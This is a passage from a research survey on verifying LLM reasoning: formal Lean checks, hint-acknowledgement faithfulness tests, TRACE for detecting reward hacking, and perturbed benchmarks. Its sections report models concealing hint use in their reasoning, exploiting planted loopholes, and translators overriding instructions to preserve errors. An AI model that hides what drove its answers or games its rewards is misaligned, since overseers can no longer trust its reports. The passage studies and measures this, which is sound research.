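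A judge too weak to solve the problem can't re-solve it, but may also be unable to follow the argument. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) similarly notes that checking a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than checking its answer. Withholding the problem as well as the answer key also prevents re-solving. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) does this with a judge that only has to report which answer a chain of thought reached. This would not work for judging validity, because a judge can't tell whether a step follows from a problem it hasn't seen.

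Another option is to show the judge one step at a time, with only the earlier steps for context. When Tyen and colleagues did this with BIG-Bench Mistake, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39.8% to 52.9%. However, judges became more likely to report mistakes in solutions that had none, since every step is another chance for a false alarm. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, a sound 12-step solution would have a 46% chance of rejection. Most solutions in the set were flawed, so reporting mistakes more often could account for much of GPT-4's improvement.

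Process reward models already score each step without seeing later text. The best one Sun and colleagues tested still failed to detect half of the missing steps, so hiding later text is not enough to ensure that a detector detects gaps.

A misleading cue can still sway a judge even when the judge has more evidence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with access to a database confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. The judge that had also seen a false warning from a supposed expert scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99.

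Sun and colleagues replaced right answers with wrong ones but not with blanks, so their results don't show how well hiding the answer would work. A direct test would give judges the same sound and flawed solutions with and without their answers. If hiding the answer helps, recall should rise by more than the false-alarm rate.

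## Derivations checked by logic programs and proof assistants

Some of VAIR's planted flaws were debatable because people can disagree about whether a step is valid. If the premises and conclusion are written in a formal language, a program can check whether the conclusion follows. The hard part is then translating ordinary sentences into that language without changing their meaning.

### Worlds where every sentence is a rule

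Translation is easy if researchers generate the sentences from formulas. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) does this for PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions about small artificial worlds. A program generates a chain of categories, turns each link into a sentence such as "Cats are carnivores", and writes a question about an individual. The grammar is simple enough for a program to parse each sentence of a model's answer into a formula and test whether it follows from the earlier ones. Many of the worlds use made-up words such as "wumpus", so general knowledge doesn't help.

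Suppose that cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and no carnivore is herbivorous. The task is to show that Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore | Valid |
| Fae is a cat, so Fae is not herbivorous | Valid, but skips a step |
| Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is a mammal | Valid, but doesn't help |
| Every carnivore is a cat | Invalid |

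The program records skipped steps separately from invalid ones, so a gap like the missing subtraction in Henry's bicycle ride would not count as an invalid inference.

Saparov and He call a whole proof correct if it contains a path of acceptable steps from the premises to the conclusion, so a "correct" proof can include invalid steps outside that path. They compared strict and lenient versions of this measure in 48 experiments with GPT-3 models, and preferred the most lenient one because it correlated best with answer accuracy. They also took the correlation as a sign that answer accuracy measures reasoning well. Choosing a measure this way is circular if the aim is to find flawed solutions with correct answers, because it favours a measure that agrees with the answer key.

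PrOntoQA's proofs have at most five steps and need only one rule of inference. Mathematics needs a much richer formal language.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A small program inside it, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every inference follows Lean's rules. This is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem sixes : (16 : ℚ) / 64 = 1 / 4 := by norm_num
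```

The statement comes before ":=" and the proof comes after it. The symbol ℚ marks the numbers as fractions. The command norm_num is a tactic, which builds a proof automatically, here by doing the arithmetic. The kernel checks whatever a tactic builds, so users don't have to trust the tactic. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for unfinished parts of a proof, so a checking system has to reject proofs that contain it.

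Lean accepts this theorem even if the student got 1/4 by striking out the sixes, because the statement doesn't include the method. To catch the error, someone has to formalise the cancelling rule: for all digits a, b and c from 1 to 9, (10a + b)/(10b + c) = a/c. Lean can then prove that the rule is false, using 13/34 as a counterexample.

However, the student never wrote that rule down, so the translator has to infer it from two crossed-out digits, and Lean can't check whether the inference is right. The same problem arises whenever an invalid step has a true conclusion, because Lean accepts any valid proof of the conclusion from the premises, even if it differs from the argument in the solution.

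### Two gaps between a step and its formal version

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a formal check can miss an error. First, the formal statement may cover more than the step does. If a solution derives b from a and then c from b, a proof that a implies c doesn't show that either step is valid. In the earlier right-triangle example, Lean could prove that the perimeter is 30 directly from the two shorter sides, without using the miscalculated hypotenuse of 16.

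Checking the steps separately can also go wrong if earlier steps become premises. A right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 can't have a hypotenuse of 16, so adding that length to the premises makes them contradictory. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean could then prove that the perimeter is 30 or 1,000.

The second gap is that the formal statement may not mean the same thing as the original step. If the translator leaves out ℚ in the theorem above, Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers and drops the remainder when it divides. Both 16/64 and 1/4 are then 0, so the theorem is still true, but Lean also accepts 13/34 = 1/4, which should be false and refute the cancelling rule.

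A good translator also has to add steps that Lean requires but people leave out. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which translates proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, requires a faithful translation to fill in these obvious steps but expose any real gap in the argument. Telling the two apart takes mathematical judgement. Translation can fail in many other ways, and *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) lists 13 kinds of faithfulness failure from a single project.

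### Translators that correct mistakes

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, measured how often translation changes whether a step is valid. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that ProcessBench's annotators had marked as free of errors, and had a language model make an invalid version of each. Eight translators then turned both versions into Lean, and a separate model tried to prove or refute the resulting statements. A translator has introduced an error if a valid step becomes a false statement, and has made a "silent correction" if an invalid step becomes a provable one. The test can't detect translations that change a step's meaning without changing whether it is true.

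In one example, an invalid step involved the equation 3ˣ = 5. Kimina, a specialised translator, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the premises were contradictory and the invalid conclusion became provable. For the valid version of the same step, Kimina correctly declared x to be a real number.

All four specialised translators made many silent corrections, while four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made fewer. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training translators to produce provable statements teaches them to repair errors. That is plausible, but size could also explain the difference, because the specialised translators have 7 or 8 billion parameters and the general models are much larger.

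They also report that the specialised translators that handled valid steps best made the most silent corrections. This could be partly due to how the rate is calculated. A translator that produces no usable Lean for an invalid step can't silently correct it, but the step still counts in the denominator. Goedel, which had the highest silent correction rate on the three harder problem sets, also failed least often to produce usable Lean.

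### FaithSieve

FaithSieve, built by Wang, Wu and colleagues, narrows the first gap by breaking a proof into small units. A language model, instructed not to correct anything, splits each written step and records what is known and what remains to be proved before and after each unit. Olympiad proofs averaged about 16 units. The model then rates how suspicious each unit looks, and about a third go on to closer checking.

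The system turns each of these units into one or more "obligations", statements that must be true for the step to be sound. The type of obligation depends on what the step does.

| The step | The obligation |
|---|---|
| States a new fact | The fact follows from what is already known |
| Replaces the goal with another | Proving the new goal is enough to prove the old one |
| Splits the problem into cases | The cases cover every possibility |
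| Offers an example | The example has the required properties |

A step that states a fact and also changes the goal produces two obligations, so the system must check the new fact before it can serve as a premise.

Purely numerical claims go to an arithmetic checker that passes any true equality. If a step cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, the checker would probably receive it as 16/64 = 1/4 and pass it. A language model also reviews each unit in ordinary language, so it could still flag the invalid method.

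For other obligations, a language model writes a Lean statement and another call to the model scores how faithful it is:

S = √(S_prem × S_conc) × S_hol

S_prem measures how well the statement preserves the premises, S_conc measures how well it preserves the conclusion, and S_hol averages five marks for the statement as a whole. Each ranges from 0 to 1. If a statement loses one of four premises and is otherwise perfect, S is √0.75, or about 0.87. A statement that reverses an implication might lose only one of the five marks and still score 0.8 on S_hol, so the system also sets separate thresholds for direction, the conclusion, and whether premises and conclusions keep their roles.

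The score determines whether a statement goes on to proof search. If a statement fails, the model revises it. If no version passes, the result is inconclusive. If one passes, a proof-search model has ten minutes to prove it, or to prove its negation if the step looked wrong. The result is also inconclusive if time runs out.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested FaithSieve on GPT-4o proofs that mathematics PhD students had marked. They compared it with direct judging, in which GPT-5.4 reads the proof and identifies the first wrong step. FaithSieve also used GPT-5.4.

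| | Olympiad, direct | Olympiad, FaithSieve | University, direct | University, FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 72.29% | 81.43% | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| Flawed proofs flagged | 189 of 197 | 189 of 197 | 66 of 70 | 64 of 70 |
| Sound proofs flagged | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |

FaithSieve's main benefit was clearing sound proofs that GPT-5.4 had wrongly flagged. It got 32 more olympiad proofs exactly right than direct judging did, 19 because it stopped flagging sound proofs and 13 because it correctly identified the faulty step in flawed ones. It flagged the same share of flawed olympiad proofs as direct judging, and a slightly smaller share of flawed university proofs.

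Local units and the gate both seem to improve accuracy. On the olympiad proofs, accuracy fell to 60.86% without local units and to 70.86% with the gate loosened or removed. Both figures are below the accuracy of direct judging, so unfiltered formal evidence can make judgments less accurate than no formal evidence. With local units but no formal checks, accuracy was 73.43%.

The gate is not very good at detecting unfaithful statements. Two experts compared 135 Lean statements with the obligations they were meant to express.

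| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts say faithful | 105 | 10 |
| Experts say unfaithful | 13 | 7 |

The gate agreed with the experts on 83% of the statements, with a kappa of about 0.28, but a gate that accepted everything would have agreed on 85%. Some of the 13 unfaithful statements the gate accepted were trivial, and others had extra assumptions or weaker conclusions. Errors can also disappear before Lean is involved. In a separate audit of 50 proofs, splitting the steps preserved the first error in only 43.

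FaithSieve used about 137 times as many tokens as direct judging. To test whether the extra computation explained the gain, Wang, Wu and colleagues gave a smaller model a similar budget on 200 solutions from BIG-Bench Mistake. FaithSieve was exactly right on 61.0% of them, compared with 55.5% for the best system without formal checks and 51.0% for a vote among 241 direct judgments. So extra computation alone didn't match FaithSieve, although these tasks, such as arithmetic and matching brackets, are unusually easy to check mechanically.

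### Checking students' proofs

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to check proofs by students in a university linear algebra course. Students wrote in ordinary language, and the system translated each step into Lean, tried to prove it, and translated the result back. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs fully correct. LeanSide marked 11 of those as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it failed to accept 27% of the correct proofs.

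The error rate for single steps was much lower. LeanSide rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps it had translated faithfully, or about 4%. But the proofs averaged more than eight steps, so a low rate per step can still produce a much higher rate per proof. Unlike FaithSieve, LeanSide reports an error when its prover fails. Some failures happened because a student used an unusual strategy and the system's library lacked the facts needed to verify it. Others happened because students hadn't stated the dimensions of a matrix, and the translator treated it as a single number.

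The translations were least faithful for wrong steps, where faithfulness mattered most. Experts judged 22 of 117 wrong steps (19%) unfaithfully translated, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose, that gave two matrices sizes that can't be multiplied. Lean rejects such a product as meaningless, so the statement would not compile. The translator kept revising the statement until it compiled, and in doing so corrected the student's mistake, despite instructions to preserve it.

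One wrong step passed without any check, because the system classified it as a known fact that the student was repeating.

### Prose and Lean from the same model

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, had Claude models write each sentence of a proof with a matching line of Lean, which avoided translating a finished solution. The models did not see Lean's output, so they couldn't repair their mistakes. If a line failed, a second model decided whether the mathematics or only the Lean code was at fault. Steps before the first failure were labelled "correct", and the failed step and all later steps were labelled "incorrect". This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps and no human marking.

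The "correct" labels seem much more reliable than the "incorrect" ones. Claude Opus 5 checked a sample of proofs, taken before the final filtering, without seeing their labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the proofs whose first failure belonged to a class that mostly reflected problems with the Lean code. But Claude had also judged 13 of 30 failed steps sound in the two largest classes they kept, so over 40% of the steps marked as first errors in those classes may be valid.

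They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these labels to check proofs written in ordinary language, and trained the same model on the human labels in PRM800K for comparison. The tests use different accuracy measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean labels |
|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench, 200 held-out proofs | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 63.1 | 72.8 |
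| IMO-GradingBench | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The first row is the weakest evidence, because the test labels come from the same process as the training labels and may share their mistakes. IMO-GradingBench is more convincing because it consists of the human-graded proofs from Luong and colleagues. The gain there shows that a model can still learn something about proofs in general from imperfect Lean labels. The gain may not be due to Lean alone, because the Lean-labelled data consists of full proofs and PRM800K does not. On ProcessBench, the model trained on Lean labels did worse. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that it flags true steps that lack a justification, which ProcessBench often counts as correct, but they haven't tested this.

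Writing Lean is much harder for small models. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and asked it for a Lean proof after its written reasoning. The reward hit rate, the share of outputs with both a correct answer and a fully verified proof, was 13.77% on hard puzzles and 4.35% on a harder set. The proofs that passed usually consisted of a single general-purpose tactic with little relation to the written reasoning, so they did not show that the reasoning was valid.

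Their alternative, PRoSFI, requires less of the model. For each step, the model writes only the conclusion as a formula, the earlier statements the conclusion depends on, and the rule used. A prover then checks whether the conclusion follows from those statements. The puzzles come with formal versions of their premises, so nobody has to translate them.

| Training on hard puzzles | Correct answer | Correct answer and sound reasoning |
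|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 91.31% | 21.97% |
| Reward for a full Lean proof | 92.29% | 33.11% |
| PRoSFI | 92.97% | 76.07% |

When only the answer was rewarded, about 76% of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. PRoSFI reduced this to about 18%. These soundness figures come from a judge model, and Chen and colleagues checked only 20 of its verdicts by hand. They write that generating Lean directly lowered both accuracy and soundness, but their results show this only for the harder set.

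A verified PRoSFI output may still contain flawed prose, because the prover sees only the formulas.

### What each result establishes

| Result | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proves the statement | The formal conclusion follows from the formal premises | The statement may not match the step, the premises may be contradictory, or the written argument may be different |
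| Lean proves the negation | The formal statement is false | The translator may have introduced the error |
| Lean proves neither | Nothing about the step | The prover may be too weak or the library incomplete |
| The translation does not compile or fails the gate | Nothing about the step | The step may be sound but vague, or wrong in a way that Lean cannot express |

Disproving a conclusion from its premises shows that the inference is invalid only if the premises are consistent. In one of FaithSieve's published cases, a solution derived 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and then concluded that a = 4/3. Lean proved from the two equations that a is not 4/3. That proof would also have succeeded if the equations had contradicted each other, but they don't, because a = 8/5 and b = −2/5 satisfy both. Cornish and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring values that make the premises true and the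 conclusion false. Wang, Wu and colleagues' explanation of the FaithSieve case also wrongly gives the value of a as 4/5, which Lean had not verified, since it had checked only that a is not 4/3.

When a language model does the translating, the kernel carries the least risk of error. Most of the risk lies with the models that split the solution, choose what to formalise and judge whether the translation is faithful, and even a perfect kernel can't make up for their mistakes. For example, if a translator silently corrected 19% of invalid steps, recall on single steps could not exceed 81%, however good the prover was.

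People can sometimes check whether a formal translation is faithful without reading Lean. LeanSide shows students an ordinary-language version of each formal statement, and Guo and colleagues asked them whether it matched what they had meant. None of the students knew enough Lean to write a proof, but they agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. However, these students were judging translations of their own reasoning, while someone checking a language model's solution has only the text.

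## Hints added to problems, and problems rewritten

The text of a solution can't show whether a model relied on something it left out. Researchers can test for this by changing the problem and seeing how the answer changes. Most of these tests provide evidence about faithfulness or a model's usual method, but only indirect evidence about validity.

### Does the reasoning mention the hint?

In a hint experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once as written and once with a hint that favours a particular option. If the answer switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. A few switches will be coincidences. With four options, a model that changes its answer at random will pick the hinted one a third of the time. Switches to the other two options show how common random changes are.

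The acknowledgement rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all answers that switched to the hinted option

A lower rate of acknowledging hints doesn't always mean more unfaithful explanations. Suppose a hint switches 30 of a model's 100 answers, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of them. The acknowledgment rate is 40%, and 18 explanations omit the hint's influence. If another model switches only 5 answers and acknowledges the hint once, its rate is 20%, but only 4 of its explanations omit the influence.

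Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the answer positions, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

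*Lie to Me* tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six categories of hint. With the five categories that add text, the models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double the 2025 figure, but the hints were more explicit and the model version may have been different.

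All of these hints pointed to wrong options, so the answers models switched to were wrong. Solutions with flawed reasoning but correct answers are more like those produced with a helpful hint, and models may report helpful hints less often. *Lie to Me* cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

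### What counts as an acknowledgement

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared classifiers on the same 10,276 answers. One classifier was Claude Sonnet 4. Another was a pipeline that accepted any reasoning containing a phrase such as "the professor suggested" and sent the rest to three judge models for a majority vote.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, pipeline | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Kappa |
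|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours the option | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Question metadata lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

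For the professor hint, the classifiers disagreed on 885 answers, and in 883 of them only the pipeline counted the hint as acknowledged. In a typical case, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the problem, and writes that it also arrives at B. The pipeline counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet doesn't, because the reasoning presents the analysis as independent. Sonnet's label is closer to the definition of faithfulness, since the experiment has already shown that the hint changed the answer. Still, someone reading the reasoning would learn that the hint was there.

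Classifiers can also disagree on many answers even when their overall rates are similar. The two rates for the grader hint differ by only 2.9 percentage points, but the classifiers disagree on 543 of the 2,829 answers (19%). The choice of classifier affects how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B comes first under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. Nobody labelled the answers by hand, so the study can't determine which classifier is more accurate.

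Young also reports an overall rate of 74.4% for phrase matching alone, but this doesn't match the study's breakdown by hint. The five rates average about 82% when weighted by the number of answers.

*Lie to Me* used a simpler keyword search to compare the models' thinking with their final responses. It found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the thinking but only 28.6% of the responses, and interpreted this as models suppressing what they know. Part of the gap could come from length, because longer text has more chances to contain a keyword. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) extends the method, and its keywords include "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which a model could easily use without referring to a hint.

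### Does silence make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can report everything that influenced an answer. In their main tests, when three small models switched answers, their explanations omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. Other faithfulness metrics, which corrupt the reasoning or make the model unlearn a step, classified many of these explanations as faithful.

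They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. Their metric, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k explanations acknowledges it. If n sampled answers switch to the hinted option and c of them acknowledge the hint, then for each question

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With two other hints, extra attempts made little difference.

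This metric has the same weakness as pass@N. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, faithful@16 would be 89%, although 87% of the explanations would omit it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random acknowledgement would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but the curve would be nearly flat if the rate of random acknowledgement were low enough. At 0.5% per explanation, faithful@16 would be only 8%.

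Their causal mediation analysis is more informative because it separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the written reasoning. Suppose the model gives the hinted option a 10% probability when it sees the original question and its original reasoning. If adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 40%, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If keeping the original question but substituting the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint raises the probability from 10% to 50%, the indirect effect is 40 points.

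With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The written steps therefore influenced the answer. But a one-sided argument for the hinted option would also have an indirect effect, and a reader wouldn't learn why the model made that argument.

The judge that looked for acknowledgements agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but its precision was only 36% and its recall only 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their comparison with the other metrics using only explanations that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

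Failing to mention a hint doesn't make the written steps invalid, whether the omission counts as unfaithful or incomplete. For example, a model that copies 1/4 from a hint but writes out a correct simplification of 16/64 has still given a valid solution.

### How early the answer is available

A test that doesn't depend on what the reasoning mentions is to stop the model partway and make it answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use this to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. Their method, TRACE, cuts the chain of thought at successive points, forces an answer at each, and measures the average reward. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Here are two invented examples:

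| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model using a shortcut | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Model working out the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.28 |

TRACE flags a solution if its score is higher than the model's average score before reinforcement learning. This threshold is valid only if the model was not already exploiting the flaw before that training.

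To get ground truth, Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted four loopholes and trained models until they exploited them.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer appears before the problem, like a problem number | Any negative answer passes |
| Programming | The prompt includes the correct solution and tells the model not to use it | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

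The researchers labelled solutions by experiment, without anyone judging the reasoning. For a loophole in the prompt, they replaced the correct answer given there with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. For a loophole in the scoring, they rescored the solution with the loophole removed.

The mathematics loophole in the prompt produces solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning. One problem asks for the greatest profit a chess knight can make by the time it returns to its starting square, if it earns two carrots each time it lands on a black square and pays one carrot per move. A knight changes colour with every move, so half of its landings are on black and the profit is always 0. The prompt began with this answer, "0." The model calculated that the knight would earn 128 carrots and pay 126, a profit of 2, but then concluded that the answer was 0 because the knight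 would pay more than it earned.

For comparison, Wang, Joshi and colleagues had a larger model read each solution and classify it as genuine or not. This monitor was Qwen2.5-72B for mathematics and Qwen2.5-32B for programming. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained with the loophole in every prompt, then solved problems with and without it. On mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 and the monitor about 0.7. On programming, TRACE reached about 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. When only part of the mathematics training data had a loophole, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

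TRACE's advantage is largest when the reasoning looks normal, but these loopholes are unusually simple. For example, a one-line program could catch a model that adds a minus sign to every answer. The F1 scores also don't measure how often TRACE flags sound solutions.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also report that TRACE can help discover unknown loopholes. They sorted solutions into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished them, and the model identified the disguised answers. But they had already told the model in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so this is weak evidence that TRACE can help discover loopholes that are unknown.

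### False alarms on easy problems

On an easy problem, a model may give correct early answers because it already knows the answer. A capable model asked for 7 × 8 can answer 56 immediately, so its TRACE score will be close to 1 even if it goes on to write a valid calculation. MCML's *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), a summary of TRACE from the Munich research centre where some of TRACE's developers work, concludes that a model with correct early answers "likely relied on a shortcut", which may not hold for easy problems.

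Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found this pattern without planted loopholes in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU, which has broad exam questions that mostly require recall, forced answers matched the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, their accuracy began near chance and improved gradually. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes at the start of the reasoning predicted the final MMLU answer more accurately in larger models. A fixed TRACE threshold could therefore produce more false alarms as models improve.

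Reasoning that continues after the model has settled on an answer may be unnecessary without being deceptive. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats it mainly as extra computation that early stopping could reduce. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because it doesn't reveal the model's confidence, but they also found that stopping early could cut token use on MMLU by up to 80% with similar accuracy.

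Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE is unsuitable for problems a model can solve without reasoning or guess from a list of options. They suggest adjusting the threshold using problems known to have no loophole. If someone suspects a particular hint, a more direct control is to remove it and rerun TRACE on the same problem. If the model can still give the correct answer early, it didn't need the hint.

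### Changed numbers and conditions

Researchers can rewrite a problem so that a memorised answer or method no longer works. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues recruited 12 PhD students to rewrite 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Each problem has two new versions, both with different answers from the original. The simple version often has different numbers but can be solved by the original method, while the hard version looks similar to the original but requires a different method.

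| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

These models are now old, but the difference between simple and hard changes still matters when using such tests. A simple change, as when 13/34 replaces 16/64, is a fairer test of whether a method was merely lucky, and o1-mini's methods did well on it. A hard change also makes the problem more difficult, so lower accuracy doesn't by itself show memorisation.

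One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting together. There are 120 possible groups and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order, and consecutive presenters must sit next to each other. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two. This is true of 20 of the 720 ordered choices of three people, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes required only that the three sit together, as in the original problem, and answered 1/12.

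In a small sample of 20 errors from each of two models, Huang and colleagues attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude's (25%) to memorised methods. Even in a clear case of memorisation, the original solution can be valid, as the counting argument for 1/12 is. The hard versions are designed to make the original method fail, even if it was sound for the original problem.

### Removing the correct option

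*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaces the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A model can no longer recognise the right answer among the options and has to reject all the others. The paper tests this on 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from private Spanish university entrance exams.

| Model | MMLU in English, original | Correct option replaced | Relative drop |
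|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

The average relative drop was 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private exams. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), the team's summary of a later version of the study, reports that models trained for reasoning had substantially smaller drops.

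Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence of memorisation, but other causes are likely too. GPT-3.5 scored 9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so it was avoiding the new option. The researchers suggest that models may have learned that "none of the others" is rarely correct. Such a model could identify the correct answer, detect that it was missing from the options, and still choose a wrong one. Adding the phrase to questions as a wrong option would help measure this avoidance.

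Errors in the answer key also lower the scores. *Lie to Me* cites an error rate of about 6.7% for MMLU. If the key marks the wrong option as correct, replacing that option may leave the real answer among the options, and a model that chooses it will be marked wrong.

### Disturbing the explanation but not the answer

*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MATCHA, a method for finding small changes to a problem that leave the answer correct but make the explanation wrong. The model must answer before explaining. MATCHA inserts random tokens into the question, about one for every five existing tokens. It then uses the model's gradients, which estimate how each token affects the output, to find replacements that change the explanation as much as possible and the answer as little as possible. A language model checks that the question still means the same thing,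 and GPT-3.5 judges the new explanation.

The table shows what happened to questions each model had originally answered correctly, averaged over two sets of arithmetic problems and one set of general-knowledge questions. The last column is the remainder.

| Model | Answer and explanation both correct | Only the answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 56.1% | 13.7% | 30.2% |
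| Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 11.9% | 42.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.6% | 11.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1% | 3.7% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 42.2% | 11.1% | 46.7% |

The answers were not very robust, despite the paper's title. The changes produced a wrong answer at least twice as often as a correct answer with a wrong explanation. Optimising the inserted tokens made fairly little difference. With Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, random tokens alone made only the explanation wrong in 10.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for MATCHA.

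The values in the middle column are also small relative to the judge's error rate. The judge, GPT-3.5, agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time, so it could have wrongly rejected the explanations in many of the apparent successes. Jiang and colleagues could check this by having the same judge assess explanations of unchanged questions.

Human annotators judged that the changes preserved the meaning of 88% to 98% of the sampled questions, but some published examples are doubtful. One change splits 48 into 4 and 8 with a stray word between them. In another example, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons, and the inserted tokens include "amps-bal". The model correctly answers 16, but its explanation treats Amps-bal as a fourth child with 2 balloons and gets 18.

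In MATCHA, the model answers before it explains, so the explanation can't have caused the answer. MATCHA can therefore show that explanations written after the answer are unstable, but not that a model ignores reasoning it writes before answering.

### From a failed variant to a single solution

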